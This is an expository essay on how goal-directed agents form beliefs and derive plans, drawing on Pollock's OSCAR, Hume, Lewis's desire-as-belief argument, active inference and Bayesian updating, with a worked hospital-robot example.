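# How goal-directed agents form beliefs and derive subgoals and plans

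## What it means to form beliefs and to make plans

An agent is a system that takes in information about its environment and acts on it. People and other animals are agents, and so are robots, chess programs and, if the definition is read broadly, thermostats. Many agents pursue goals, which requires them to find out about their surroundings and decide what to do. Philosophers have written about both tasks since Aristotle, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to build machines that perform them.

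A woman wants to see an old friend in the next town. Seeing the friend is her *final goal*, a state of affairs she pursues for its own sake. She thinks that a train leaves at ten past nine. This is a *belief*, which represents the world as being a certain way, and she may hold it firmly or only give it a probability. Because she believes the train will get her there, being on it becomes a *subgoal*, a state an agent pursues because it believes that reaching it helps achieve another goal. A *plan* is a set of steps that an agent expects to achieve a goal. One plan is to buy a ticket, board the train, and walk from the station. Plans can be incomplete, and this one probably leaves out which seat she will take. She may also have thought of a plan that uses the bus. She has an *intention* only when she commits to one of these plans.

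The philosopher John Pollock built a computer architecture for rational agents on the division between what he calls, in *Rational Cognition*, *epistemic cognition*, which is about what to believe, and *practical cognition*, which is about what to do. An agent has beliefs about its surroundings, and it likes or dislikes its situation as those beliefs represent it. When it dislikes something, it chooses actions to change it, and the changed surroundings give it new beliefs. Epistemic cognition serves practical cognition by supplying the facts that choosing requires. Pollock points out in *Planning Agents* that an agent in a complicated world may still spend more time on beliefs than on choices.

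Pollock treats forming beliefs and making plans as different processes rather than one process applied to two subjects, but he also says that the division "is not a clean one". The difference is one of degree and depends on how directly a piece of thinking connects with forming a belief or taking an action. If indirect connections count, all epistemic cognition becomes practical, because the point of having beliefs is to act on them. Some mental processes fall outside rational cognition altogether. In Pollock's example, someone who sees pink elephants may be ill or drunk but is not irrational for seeing them.

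### Aristotle, Hume and direction of fit

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises. In science, the conclusion is a truth that the thinker grasps. Aristotle, in *De Motu Animalium, Chapter 7*, describes a practical counterpart, in which the conclusion is an action. For example, an agent needs a covering, and a coat is a covering, so it needs a coat. It ought to make what it needs, so it makes a coat. The premises are of two kinds, "of the good and of the possible". One concerns what is worth having, and the other how to get it. Aristotle also saw that the agent reasons backwards from the end. A coat first requires B, and B requires A, so the agent starts with A. Hitchcock, in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, finds the same procedure in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The agent looks for a means to the end, then for a means to that means, and stops at something within its power. If several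 means would do, it looks for the easiest and finest.

David Hume asked which of the two premises moves an agent to act. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he answers that reason alone never does. Reason discovers what causes what, but learning that a cause and an effect are connected doesn't move a person who cares about neither. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt or go to market, and without some such want the sum would not lead him to do anything. This is why Hume calls reason "the slave of the passions". He also gives an early account of subgoals. He writes that willing a means is "only secondary" because it rests on the supposition that the means will produce the desired effect. An agent that finds this supposition false becomes indifferent to the means.

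Some philosophers disagree with Hume and hold that judging something good can lead to action without any prior desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon among them. Pollock disagrees with Hume on a different point. Hume thought a passion could be criticized only if it rests on a false belief or involves choosing a means that will not work. Pollock holds that a desire can also be criticized if satisfying it would bring about a situation the agent likes less than some alternative. Hitchcock illustrates this with addicts who know they would be better off without the craving.

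Later philosophers described Hume's contrast in terms of *direction of fit*. Beliefs should match the world, so when the two disagree, the belief has to change. When the world doesn't match a goal, the mismatch is a reason to act. *Direction of Fit* gives the usual labels, mind-to-world for beliefs and world-to-mind for desires. In Elizabeth Anscombe's standard example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the man's list says butter and he buys lard, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if he buys lard and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the record.

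This picture is hard to improve on, but turning it into a definition has proved difficult. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that it cannot be done. Their main target is a proposal by Michael Smith. Roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the agent has a perception to the contrary, while a desire that it be so tends to persist and disposes the agent to bring it about. Sobel and Copp reply with a driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. They also describe a fair-weather fan who stops wanting her team to win once it starts losing, so her desire changes with the facts as a belief should. Requiring the agent to *believe* the contrary, and not merely to have it appear so, would handle the driver but make the definition of belief circular.

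Appealing to what beliefs and desires ought to do, instead of what they do, does not easily solve the problem either. The proposal that a belief ought to be held only when it is true, while a desire may properly go unsatisfied, assumes that we can already tell truth from satisfaction, which is the distinction we needed to explain.

These objections seem strong against direction of fit as an account of what beliefs and desires ultimately are. They matter less when someone has already separated the two. If a robot's designer stores a map in one file and a list of deliveries in another, the designer knows to correct the map when it doesn't match the corridor. The objections matter more for an animal or a trained neural network, whose states aren't labeled as beliefs or desires.

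### From intentions to working programs

In Aristotle's examples the agent acts at once, as when it needs a coat and "straightway" gets to work. This leaves little room for deciding today to do something next week. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that such an intention is a separate kind of state, rather than a combination of desires and beliefs as the traditional view held. As Hitchcock summarises the argument, people adopt partial plans so that their thinking can reach beyond the present and they can coordinate with their own later activities and with other people. Programmers adopted the distinction in belief-desire-intention architectures, which are designs for software agents with beliefs, desires (their goals) and intentions (their plans). Pollock names the Procedural Reasoning System, or PRS (1987), as the first to be implemented.

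Pollock's own architecture, OSCAR, belongs to the same family. He began the project in the mid-1980s to formulate a general theory of rationality and test it by running it as a program. He assumed that an agent knows very little of what is true around it, just as a person can adopt a kitten while knowing next to nothing about almost all other kittens. OSCAR's core is therefore a program for *defeasible reasoning*, whose conclusions are reasonable now but may have to be withdrawn after more information or more thought. Hitchcock counts seven components in its model of practical reasoning, because Pollock adds likings to beliefs and intentions and splits both likings and desires into several types. Pollock reports in *OSCAR* that nearly all of the architecture had been running since the early 1990s. He also calls it a skeleton, since a complete agent would need sensors, parts to act with and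 many more rules of inference. OSCAR is best taken as an unusually detailed design, and much less as proof that such an agent would cope in the world.

### Predicting and steering

Similarly, in their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. Their online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares the word "intelligence" to "engine", which refers to anything that does a certain job, however it works inside. For example, the stock market predicts short-term share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate.

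Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish prediction from steering by whether greater skill leads to agreement. As two minds with the same information get better at predicting the world, their predictions become more alike because there is only one world to be right about. Two equally able generals, however, can still fight for opposite outcomes. Predictions can also be scored by a common rule, but the rule must be chosen carefully. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to what actually happened, and one outcome happens eight times in ten. Always declaring that outcome certain scores 0.8 on average, while honest forecasts of 80% and 20% score only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print 0.64.) Scoring by the logarithm of the probability removes this reward for overconfidence.

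The distinction between predicting and steering partly matches Pollock's division between beliefs and goals. Neither account expects to find the two in separate parts of an agent. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that predicting well requires steering, because it involves designing experiments and choosing what to think about next.

The two accounts are less alike than they seem, though. Pollock describes processes inside an agent that work on its beliefs and likings, and the stock market, which predicts well, has no obvious beliefs or likings. The accounts also classify planning differently. Yudkowsky and Soares list it under steering, while Pollock came to think that epistemic cognition should construct the plans, by reasoning about what various sequences of actions would achieve. Practical cognition should then pose the planning problem, evaluate the results, adopt a plan and direct its execution.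 Yudkowsky and Soares grade predictions by accuracy, but Pollock doubts that truth is always what an agent needs from its beliefs. For someone crossing a lawn, knowing that people who walk over tricycles tend to fall is more useful than getting the quantum mechanics right.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the definition merges understanding with acting, so that any sufficiently intelligent system counts as an agent that shapes the world. This is a fair warning about the word "intelligence", but understanding and acting are still different kinds of work. The argument about experiments doesn't rely on the definition, and it offers a separate reason to think that strong predictors will also have to steer.

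### A robot and two cupboards

An example helps separate questions about belief from questions about planning. A hospital robot must bring a medicine box to a bedside. The box is in one of two locked cupboards, A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The robot must first fetch a key that fits both, and it has time to open only one. It can use a label scanner that identifies the right cupboard 80% of the time, whichever one holds the box. Success is worth 10 and failure 0.

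The robot's final goal is to have the box at the bedside. Its subgoals are to hold the key and to have the right cupboard open. The 60/40 split is a belief. If the robot has recorded that the box is in A when it is really in B, it needs to correct the record. If the box is still in a cupboard, the robot needs to move it to the bedside to achieve its goal.

Several of the robot's questions are epistemic: which cupboard holds the box, where the key is, how far one scanner reading should shift the 60/40 split, and how likely the robot is to end up with the box if it opens A. The answers would be the same whether a delivery were worth 1,000 or nothing. Whether to use the scanner and which cupboard to open are practical questions, and their answers also depend on the value of success.

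"Which cupboard is the box in?" and "Which cupboard should the robot open?" are different questions, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose the robot has no scanner and A's door jams half the time. The box is still more likely to be in A, but opening A would now succeed only 30% of the time, against 40% for B, so the robot should open B.

Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, divides practical cognition into four tasks: selecting goals, constructing plans, selecting plans and executing them. He would leave the second to epistemic reasoning. For the robot, selecting a goal means taking on this delivery, perhaps ahead of recharging its battery. Constructing plans means working out sequences of actions that might succeed, such as fetching the key and opening A, fetching the key and opening B, or scanning first and opening the cupboard that the scan indicates. Selecting a plan means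 adopting one of these, or only the part they share. Since every plan includes fetching the key, the robot can commit to that and choose the cupboard later. Executing the plan requires new beliefs at nearly every step. For example, the robot has to check that it has the key before it sets off for either door.

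## Why deciding what to believe differs from deciding what to do

The hospital robot has to decide which cupboard to open and which cupboard to believe the box is in. Pollock gives three arguments against the view that one decision procedure could cover both questions, a view he reports has been common in AI.

### Regress, action and ties

Suppose that adopting a belief is an action that an agent chooses like any other. To choose well, the agent needs beliefs about its circumstances. For example, the robot should open A only if the box is likely enough to be there, so it needs a belief about the box before it can choose. If it also chooses that belief, it needs earlier beliefs on which to base that choice, and it must have chosen those too. Pollock concludes that this leads to an infinite regress.

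The obvious way to stop the regress is to let the agent form some beliefs without choosing them. When the robot's camera picks up a key, the robot does not consider whether believing in the key would be useful. But then Pollock is right that some belief formation is not choosing. I think the argument is sound but limited. It shows that an agent cannot choose *all* its beliefs, but does not rule out choosing a few of them. It also does not apply to a system that produces both beliefs and actions by a fixed rule without choosing either.

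Pollock thinks that deciding what to do can largely be reduced to deciding what to believe, by treating it as working out what one *should* do, which at least looks like a factual question. But a woman can conclude that she should get up and still stay in bed. Her conclusion is a belief, and he holds that getting up takes a further practical decision.

"Decision" may be too strong a word here. An engineer could connect the robot's parts so that the belief "I should open A" starts the motor without further thought. But that connection would not be another belief. If the engineer replaced it with the belief "I should do what I believe I should do", the robot would stand still. So an agent needs something besides beliefs to make it move, but a simple physical connection may be enough.

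Pollock's remaining argument is that an agent should treat ties between beliefs differently from ties between actions. Suppose a man is in a windowless room. Jones, whom he trusts, tells him it is raining, and then Smith, whom he trusts just as much, tells him it is not. Pollock says that with no other evidence, the man should believe neither claim. In the medieval tale of Buridan's ass, the animal stands midway between two equally good bales of hay and starves because it cannot decide between them. A rational animal would pick one at random. Pollock therefore calls epistemic cognition *skeptical* and practical cognition *credulous*, using a distinction he credits to Horty, Touretzky and Thomason.

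An agent that believes in degrees does not have to suspend judgement about the rain. It can give rain a probability of 50%, which is a definite opinion. Doing nothing is also sometimes a sensible choice. If a farmer were on the way with oats, the ass might do well to wait. But standing still is one of the ass's options, and in the story it is the worst one, whereas a believer can stay at 50% for as long as the evidence is balanced without making a mistake.

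Choosing at random also makes sense only for actions, not beliefs. If the box is equally likely to be in either cupboard, the robot can toss a coin to decide which to open. If the coin picks A, that gives the robot no reason to think the box is there. A robot that let the coin settle its belief would become sure of something without evidence, and might decline to check even if checking took no effort. This seems to me the hardest of the three arguments to escape, because it applies however the agent works inside.

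### Can a desire be a belief about what is good?

The philosopher David Lewis argued in two papers, published in 1988 and 1996, that a precise version of the idea that wanting something is just believing it to be good contradicts decision theory. If the idea were right, an agent might not need desires separate from its beliefs, even if believing and acting differ.

Lewis's agent gives every proposition A a probability P(A) and a value V(A). The value is an expected value. It averages over the different ways in which A could come true, weighting each by its probability given A. Lewis writes A° for the proposition that A is good. The *desire-as-belief thesis* is then

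V(A) = P(A°).

According to the thesis, someone who is 70% sure that it would be good for the town to build a bridge wants the bridge to degree 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis applies only to rational agents, and it must hold whatever they learn. "Good" can mean almost anything here. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, point out that it could mean "satisfies my desires", so Lewis's argument also threatens people who think that value is subjective.

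The proof is short in the form that Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, give it. It needs one more assumption, *Invariance*, which is that learning that A is true does not change the value of A. This is plausible because V(A) already averages over the ways A could be true, on the supposition that it is. Before the agent learns A, the thesis makes the value of A equal to P(A°). Afterwards it makes the value equal to P(A°|A), the probability of A° given A. By Invariance these are the same number, so

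P(A°|A) = P(A°).

Whether the town builds the bridge must therefore tell the agent nothing about whether building it would be good.

An agent can satisfy this condition for a while, but some news will make it fail. Suppose the town may or may not build the bridge, building it may or may not be good, and all four combinations are equally likely. The probability that building it would be good is then 1/2, both overall and given that the town builds it. A reliable friend now tells the agent that the town will build the bridge, or building it would be good, or both. This rules out the case where the town doesn't build it and building it wouldn't be good, and leaves the other three at 1/3 each. The probability that building it would be good rises to 2/3 overall but stays at 1/2 given that the town builds it. The thesis now implies that the bridge's value is 2/3, but together with Invariance it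 implies that the value is 1/2.

Lewis concluded that we should give up the thesis and keep the rule for updating probabilities. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) explains that replacing the equals sign with "nearly equals" or "is proportional to" does not help, because new information can make the two sides very different.

Huw Price had already proposed a repair in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989), setting V(A) equal to P(A°|A). In the bridge example this value stays at 1/2 after the friend's message, so no contradiction arises. According to Campbell's reconstruction in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (2017), Lewis answered that Price's formula amounts to V(A) = P(G|A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. All rational agents would then measure their options against the same G, so any two with the same beliefs would want the same things.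 Lewis did not try to refute this form of anti-Humeanism, because the anti-Humeans he had in mind allow equally informed people to want different things. Campbell replies that each agent could have its own G.

Campbell also argues that the original thesis, properly understood, makes P(A°) itself a conditional probability, so no update could break the independence. This is riskier because Lewis argued in 1976 that no ordinary proposition has a probability that always matches a conditional probability in this way, a result Campbell considers controversial. Price's repair does not depend on whether Lewis is right, because it uses the conditional probability directly.

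Hájek and Pettit let the proposition A° vary with the agent's state of mind. If "the bridge is good" means "I approve of the bridge", then a change in the agent's attitudes can change what the sentence means, whereas Lewis's proof assumes that its meaning is fixed. Lewis anticipated this move and called it too easy, since for nearly any degree of desire, some proposition has a matching probability. The proposal also makes disagreement hard to explain, because if Ann reports her approval and Ben reports his disapproval, both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who think their minds are similar can treat the difference as a sign that one of them has made a mistake, and so still have something to argue about.

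Bradley and List keep goodness fixed and separate facts from values. In their model, the agent's probabilities for evaluative claims are independent of its probabilities for everything else, so purely factual news never changes what it thinks is good. The friend's message is not purely factual, since it mixes facts with values. The model seems wrong for a bridge, because news that the bridge would flood a village should change anyone's mind about whether it is good. It is more plausible for complete descriptions of the facts, which leave nothing factual to learn, and Bradley and List think the thesis is least objectionable there.

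They reject Invariance when facts and values are correlated. In their example, a decathlete is poor at sprinting but good at the high jump, so she hopes that athletic merit depends more on jumping. If she learns that she will sprint well, she may instead hope that it depends more on sprinting.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance. Lewis worked with Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which a proposition the agent is already certain of has a value of zero, because it is no longer news. Schwarz, however, derives Invariance from Jeffrey's theory, and the dispute appears to depend on whether the zero point of the value scale is reset after each update. Bradley and Stefánsson show that even without Invariance, every version of the simple thesis with only two levels of goodness fails. They defend the thesis in Broome's *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991) that a rational agent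 desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness, provided that the content of claims about value can vary. Broome thinks that both followers and opponents of Hume can accept this thesis.

Lewis's theorem therefore shows only that an agent cannot treat its desire for A as the probability of one fixed proposition, "A is good", and also update in the normal way. Its desires may still depend on what it thinks is good. Lewis also does not rule out the formula P(G|A), which is easy to build into a machine if G means that the machine reaches its goal.

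### Planning as inference

Researchers have built planners on a similar idea. Ordinary inference works back from an observation to its probable causes. *Planning as inference* treats a goal as though the agent had already observed it, and works back to the actions that probably led there. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) traces the approach to papers by Attias in 2003 and by Toussaint and Storkey in 2006. The approach is attractive largely because methods designed for perception can then also produce plans.

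In the version of the robot's problem where A's door jams half the time, opening A succeeds with probability 0.3 and opening B with probability 0.4. If the robot is initially equally likely to open either cupboard, the probability that it opened B, given that it succeeded, is 0.4 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 57%. Conditioning on success therefore correctly favors B.

But the same calculation lowers the probability that the box is in A from 60% to 43%, although the robot has learned nothing about the box. Storing 43% as its belief would be wishful thinking. The robot has to keep using 60% for predicting and use 43% only for choosing what to do.

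The method can also make bad choices in larger problems. When goals come in degrees, these planners commonly weight each outcome by the exponential of its reward. Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 3 one time in five and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected reward is only 0.6, but after exponentiation its weight is 0.2 × e³ + 0.8, or about 4.8, compared with about 2.7 for the safe option. The planner favours the gamble because it conditions on a good result, and given a good result, the gamble probably succeeded. Researchers call this *optimistic inference*. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* describes the related mistake of picking a goal purely for its desirability and only then inferring how to reach it, which could lead a person to plan their finances around winning the lottery.

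An agent can choose its actions but not its luck, so it must not infer good luck from its wish to succeed. Inference can be adapted to avoid this error, but doing so separates planning from ordinary inference again. Methods of inference differ in how they weight *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) shows that planning requires its own set of weights, and that the types of inference previously used for it work well only where chance plays a small part. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference as a correction to the usual objective.

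### Expected free energy

Active inference, a more ambitious programme, grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain. In this theory, an agent has a model that predicts what it will sense. When a prediction fails, the agent can either revise the prediction (perception) or change the world until the prediction comes true (action). The model represents goals as observations that the agent expects or prefers. *Hierarchical Active Inference* describes the value of an outcome as part of the agent's prior beliefs, so the agent needs no separate record of it.

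To plan ahead, the agent compares plans by their *expected free energy*, G, and favours plans with a low one. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, describes its two parts as pragmatic and epistemic. With o for future observations and s for the hidden state of the world, it is

G = −E[log p̂(o)] − E[log q(s|o) − log q(s)].

In this formula, q stands for the agent's predictions if it follows the plan, p̂ is the distribution of observations it prefers, and E is an average over what it predicts. The pragmatic part, −E[log p̂(o)], is large when the plan will probably lead to observations the agent does not prefer. The epistemic part is the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state, and it lowers G. Nuijten and colleagues instead divide G into risk (how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones) and ambiguity (how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent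 knew the state). They also add a term for what the agent would learn about its own model.

In the original cupboard problem, where the doors work, let p̂ be 0.9 for success and 0.1 for failure, with no preference among scanner readings. The results for the three plans, calculated with natural logarithms, are as follows.

| Plan | Pragmatic cost | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open A | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
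| Open B | 1.42 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Scan, then open the cupboard the scanner picks | 0.54 | 0.67 | −0.13 |

Scanning first is best. All three plans gain the same information, because opening either cupboard reveals where the box was, so here the pragmatic cost decides the order. In other problems, the epistemic part can lead an agent to look at something first. Nuijten and colleagues tested this in simulations that included a T-shaped maze, where a cue shows which arm holds the reward. The terms they had added to encourage information-seeking did produce it. They also proved that an agent can find such plans by minimizing a single quantity of the kind active inference already uses for perception and learning.

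This weakens Pollock's claim that beliefs and choices need different processes. The regress argument doesn't apply to an active inference agent, because it settles its beliefs by minimizing a quantity and does not choose them. Active inference also explains how beliefs lead to action. To raise its arm, the agent predicts the feeling of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm to match. These reflexes connect belief to movement but are not beliefs themselves.

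### Do preferences bring desire back?

The table depends on two distributions, q and p̂. If we swap the 0.9 and the 0.1, the robot still assigns probability 0.6 to the box being in A, but it now ranks opening B above opening A. Evidence about the box should change q but not p̂. q therefore works as a belief and p̂ as a desire under the direction-of-fit test, even though both are probability distributions.

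Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that a single prediction cannot serve as both a belief and a desire. They are responding to the claim, made by some supporters of active inference, that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". On that view, a woman reaching for a mug would have to predict that her hand is already there, and hold the prediction so firmly that contrary evidence from her senses does not correct it. Yet people watch their hands as they reach and adjust if something knocks them off course. Yon and colleagues add that people with addictions may crave a drug they expect not to enjoy. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same difficulty for speech, because a speaker has to track both where the tongue is and where it should go.

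Some defenders of active inference keep the distinction between belief and desire. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) address the worry that the mathematics contains no term for desire. According to Krupnik's summary, they answer that preferred states can count as desired ones, and that a further parameter can represent how strong the desire is. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), including Friston, go further and write that the theory "explicitly preserves" the classical structure. They treat updated probabilities about hidden states as beliefs and prior preferences over observations as desires, so an agent can believe it is in one state while wanting to observe something else.

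Others still hope to do without the distinction between belief and desire. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) appeal to "first priors", predictions that take priority over the rest. Krupnik describes these as innate expectations of being in the bodily states typical of one's kind. He calls the distinction unnecessary and treats desire as a hierarchy of inferences that begins with how the agent is feeling and ends with how confident it is in a course of action.

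The defenders who keep the distinction between belief and desire seem to be right. First priors may explain where some desires come from, but an expectation of being fed that persists through hours of hunger and makes the animal look for food functions as a desire. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) still calls preferred outcomes "prior beliefs", which is harmless as mathematics as long as nobody mistakes them for forecasts.

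The distinction between deciding what to believe and deciding what to do need not be sharp, and Pollock concedes that it is a matter of degree. For example, the robot needs a belief about how long it would take to fetch the key only because it has a delivery to make. Its decision to use the scanner is practical, but the scan only gives it a better belief.

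## Forming beliefs from incomplete evidence

The hospital robot starts out 60% sure that the box is in cupboard A, and its scanner is right only 80% of the time. Most of what an agent learns about its surroundings comes from evidence like the scanner's readings, which supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. There are two main accounts of how an agent should use such evidence. In Bayesian updating, the agent gives each possibility a probability and recalculates it when evidence arrives. In defeasible reasoning, which Pollock built into OSCAR, the agent draws definite conclusions from reasons and withdraws them if better reasons turn up.

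### Bayes' rule

People believe some things more strongly than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls these strengths *degrees of belief*, or *credences*. Bayesians treat them as probabilities, and most of them hold that new evidence should change them by Bayes' rule:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E).

H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H), the *prior*, is the agent's credence in H before it gets the evidence, and P(H|E) is its credence afterwards. P(E|H), the *likelihood*, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Dividing by P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, makes the new credences add up to 1.

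Suppose the robot scans and gets the reading "A".

| | Box in A | Box in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before the scan | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Probability of reading "A" | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| The two multiplied | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Credence after the scan | 0.857 | 0.143 | 1 |

If the reading is "B" instead, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, and the credence in A falls to 0.12/0.44, or 0.273. The robot expects the reading "A" with probability 0.56 and "B" with probability 0.44. The average of 0.857 and 0.273, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.6, which is the robot's credence in A before the scan. So the robot can expect the scan to change its credence in A, but it can't expect the scan to raise it on average. If it could, it ought to be more confident in A already.

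A second reading of "A" would raise the credence to 0.96, while a "B" after an "A" would bring it back to 0.6. These figures assume the scanner's errors are independent. If a smudged label caused the first error, it will probably cause the same error again, so the second scan provides much less evidence.

### Keeping track of a changing world

The box may also move while the robot is busy. Researchers usually study this kind of problem as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In a POMDP the agent can't see the true state of the environment. Its actions change the state with certain probabilities, and it receives rewards and imperfect observations. The agent keeps a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the states the environment may be in. Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference*, give the standard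 update after an action a and an observation o:

b′(s′) = P(o|s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′|s, a) b(s) / η.

The old belief state is b, the new one is b′, and the *transition model* P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The agent first computes the sum, which predicts the probability of each state after the action. It then weights each of these probabilities by the likelihood of what it observed, and *normalises* them, dividing by their total η so that they add up to 1.

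Suppose the robot goes to fetch the key, and there is a 10% chance that a nurse moves the box to the other cupboard in the meantime. The predicted probability of A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the robot then scans and reads "A", the weights are 0.58 × 0.8 = 0.464 for A and 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.084 for B. Normalising gives A a probability of 0.847, slightly less than before because the box may have moved while the robot was away. Scanning doesn't move the box, so the prediction step changed nothing in the earlier calculation.

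*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) uses POMDPs in which each state produces exactly one observation. The likelihoods are then all 1 or 0, so the agent rules out the states that don't fit what it saw and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

Once the robot has updated its belief state, it can discard the individual readings. Arcieri and colleagues explain that the belief state holds everything in the history of actions and observations that matters for choosing the next action. Using it is much more efficient than keeping the full history, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. They also cite earlier work in which agents performed better when they learned from a belief state than from the raw history, even when a Transformer, the design behind most language models, processed the history.

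The update formula does not use the POMDP's rewards, so a thief who wanted the box would have to update on the reading "A" exactly as the robot does.

### Reasons and defeaters

Pollock's account requires less than Bayes' rule, which needs a prior and a likelihood for everything that matters. His agent has some built-in patterns of inference that are usually reliable in its environment, each with a strength that should match its reliability. In the code for Pollock's program OSCAR, for example, perceiving that something is so is a reason of strength 0.98 to believe it. Another pattern is the *statistical syllogism*. If most things of one kind have some property, that is a reason to believe that a particular thing of that kind has it. An agent can discover new statistics and reason from them in this way, but it can't learn all its patterns from experience, because it needs some of them to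 learn anything.

A *defeater* is a reason to give up an inference. Suppose a robot concludes that an object is red because it looks red. If a reliable colleague says that it isn't red, the robot has a *rebutting defeater*, a reason to believe the opposite. If the robot learns instead that a red lamp is shining on the object, it has an *undercutting defeater*. The object may still be red, but a white object would look red under that lamp too, so looking red is no longer evidence of the object's colour. In Bayesian terms, the red appearance is equally likely whether or not the object is red, so it leaves the prior unchanged.

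Defeaters can have defeaters of their own. Pollock gives four rules for working out which conclusions stand:

1. A conclusion stands if it is a starting point, such as a perception, or if at least one undefeated argument supports it. Otherwise it does not stand.
2. An argument is undefeated if every inference in it is undefeated, and only then.
3. If an undefeated argument supports a defeater for one of an argument's inferences, that argument is defeated.
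4. If no undefeated argument supports such a defeater, the argument is undefeated.

Suppose the robot has heard about the lamp only from a porter, and a nurse then says that the porter was talking about another room. The robot has no reason to doubt the nurse, so by rule 4 the argument from her remark is undefeated. By rule 3 it defeats the argument for the lamp based on the porter's remark. No undefeated argument now supports the lamp, so by rule 4 the robot can again believe that the object is red. In one of Pollock's examples, an object called Fred looks red, and later it looks blue to an observer who has just learned that he is wearing blue-tinted glasses. OSCAR does not conclude that Fred has turned blue, and still believes that Fred is red.

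When two reasons conflict, an agent should follow the stronger one, but Pollock says he is not confident that OSCAR handles differences in strength correctly. A Bayesian can easily weigh conflicting reasons if the relevant probabilities are known. Suppose a camera is right about redness 90% of the time and a colleague 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the object was initially as likely to be red as not. If the camera says red and the colleague disagrees, the probability of red is (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 69%, compared with 90% if the robot had only the camera's report.

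*Pollock on probability in epistemology* (Fitelson, 2010) raises a harder problem, this time for the statistical syllogism. Jim tests positive for a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 men of his age. The test is wrong one time in a thousand, whether or not a man has the disease. Among a million such men, about 100 have the disease and nearly all of them test positive, but so do about 1,000 healthy men. About 91% of the men who test positive are therefore healthy. By the statistical syllogism, Jim's positive test is a strong reason to believe that he is healthy.

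That sounds backwards, since the test has lowered the probability that he is healthy from 99.99% to 91%. Bayesians can distinguish evidence that leaves a conclusion probable from evidence that makes it *more* probable, and Fitelson sees no obvious way for Pollock to explain the case. The objection seems right about reasons, but it does less to undermine the resulting belief. Jim is probably healthy, but the reason is that the disease is rare, so an agent that recorded the positive test as its reason would give a very strange explanation of its belief.

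### The lottery paradox

The four rules work when the agent can start from an argument that has no possible defeaters. The two witnesses who disagree about the rain provide no such argument, because each report is a reason to reject the other. Two solutions then satisfy the rules, one in which Jones's report is undefeated and one in which Smith's is. Pollock accepts an argument only if it is undefeated in every solution, so the agent accepts neither report. He calls this *collective defeat*. Rule 4 therefore holds within each solution but not for the final verdict, where two arguments can defeat each other and both fail.

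The philosopher Henry Kyburg's *lottery paradox* (1961) is a larger case. A fair lottery has a million tickets and one winner. Ticket 1 will almost certainly lose, so the statistical syllogism gives the agent a reason to believe that it will lose. The agent has an equally good reason to believe that each of the other tickets will lose. But if it believes this about every ticket, it has to conclude that no ticket will win, and it knows that one will.

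On Pollock's account, the reasons for believing that all the other tickets will lose combine into a reason for believing that ticket 1 will win. The same is true of every ticket. The rules allow a million solutions, each with a different winner, so no ticket loses in all of them. The agent should therefore not believe that any particular ticket will lose. It can still believe that each one is very unlikely to win, which is a good reason not to buy one.

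Several theories, including one that Pollock published in 1986, have trouble with a version of the lottery story in which the agent knows about the lottery only from a newspaper. From the million conclusions that each ticket will lose, the agent could infer that no ticket will win, and so that the newspaper is wrong. The report would then provide an argument against itself, and the agent would have to stop believing an ordinary news story. Pollock's 1995 theory avoids this because one ticket wins in every solution, so the argument that they all lose always fails and the agent can believe the newspaper.

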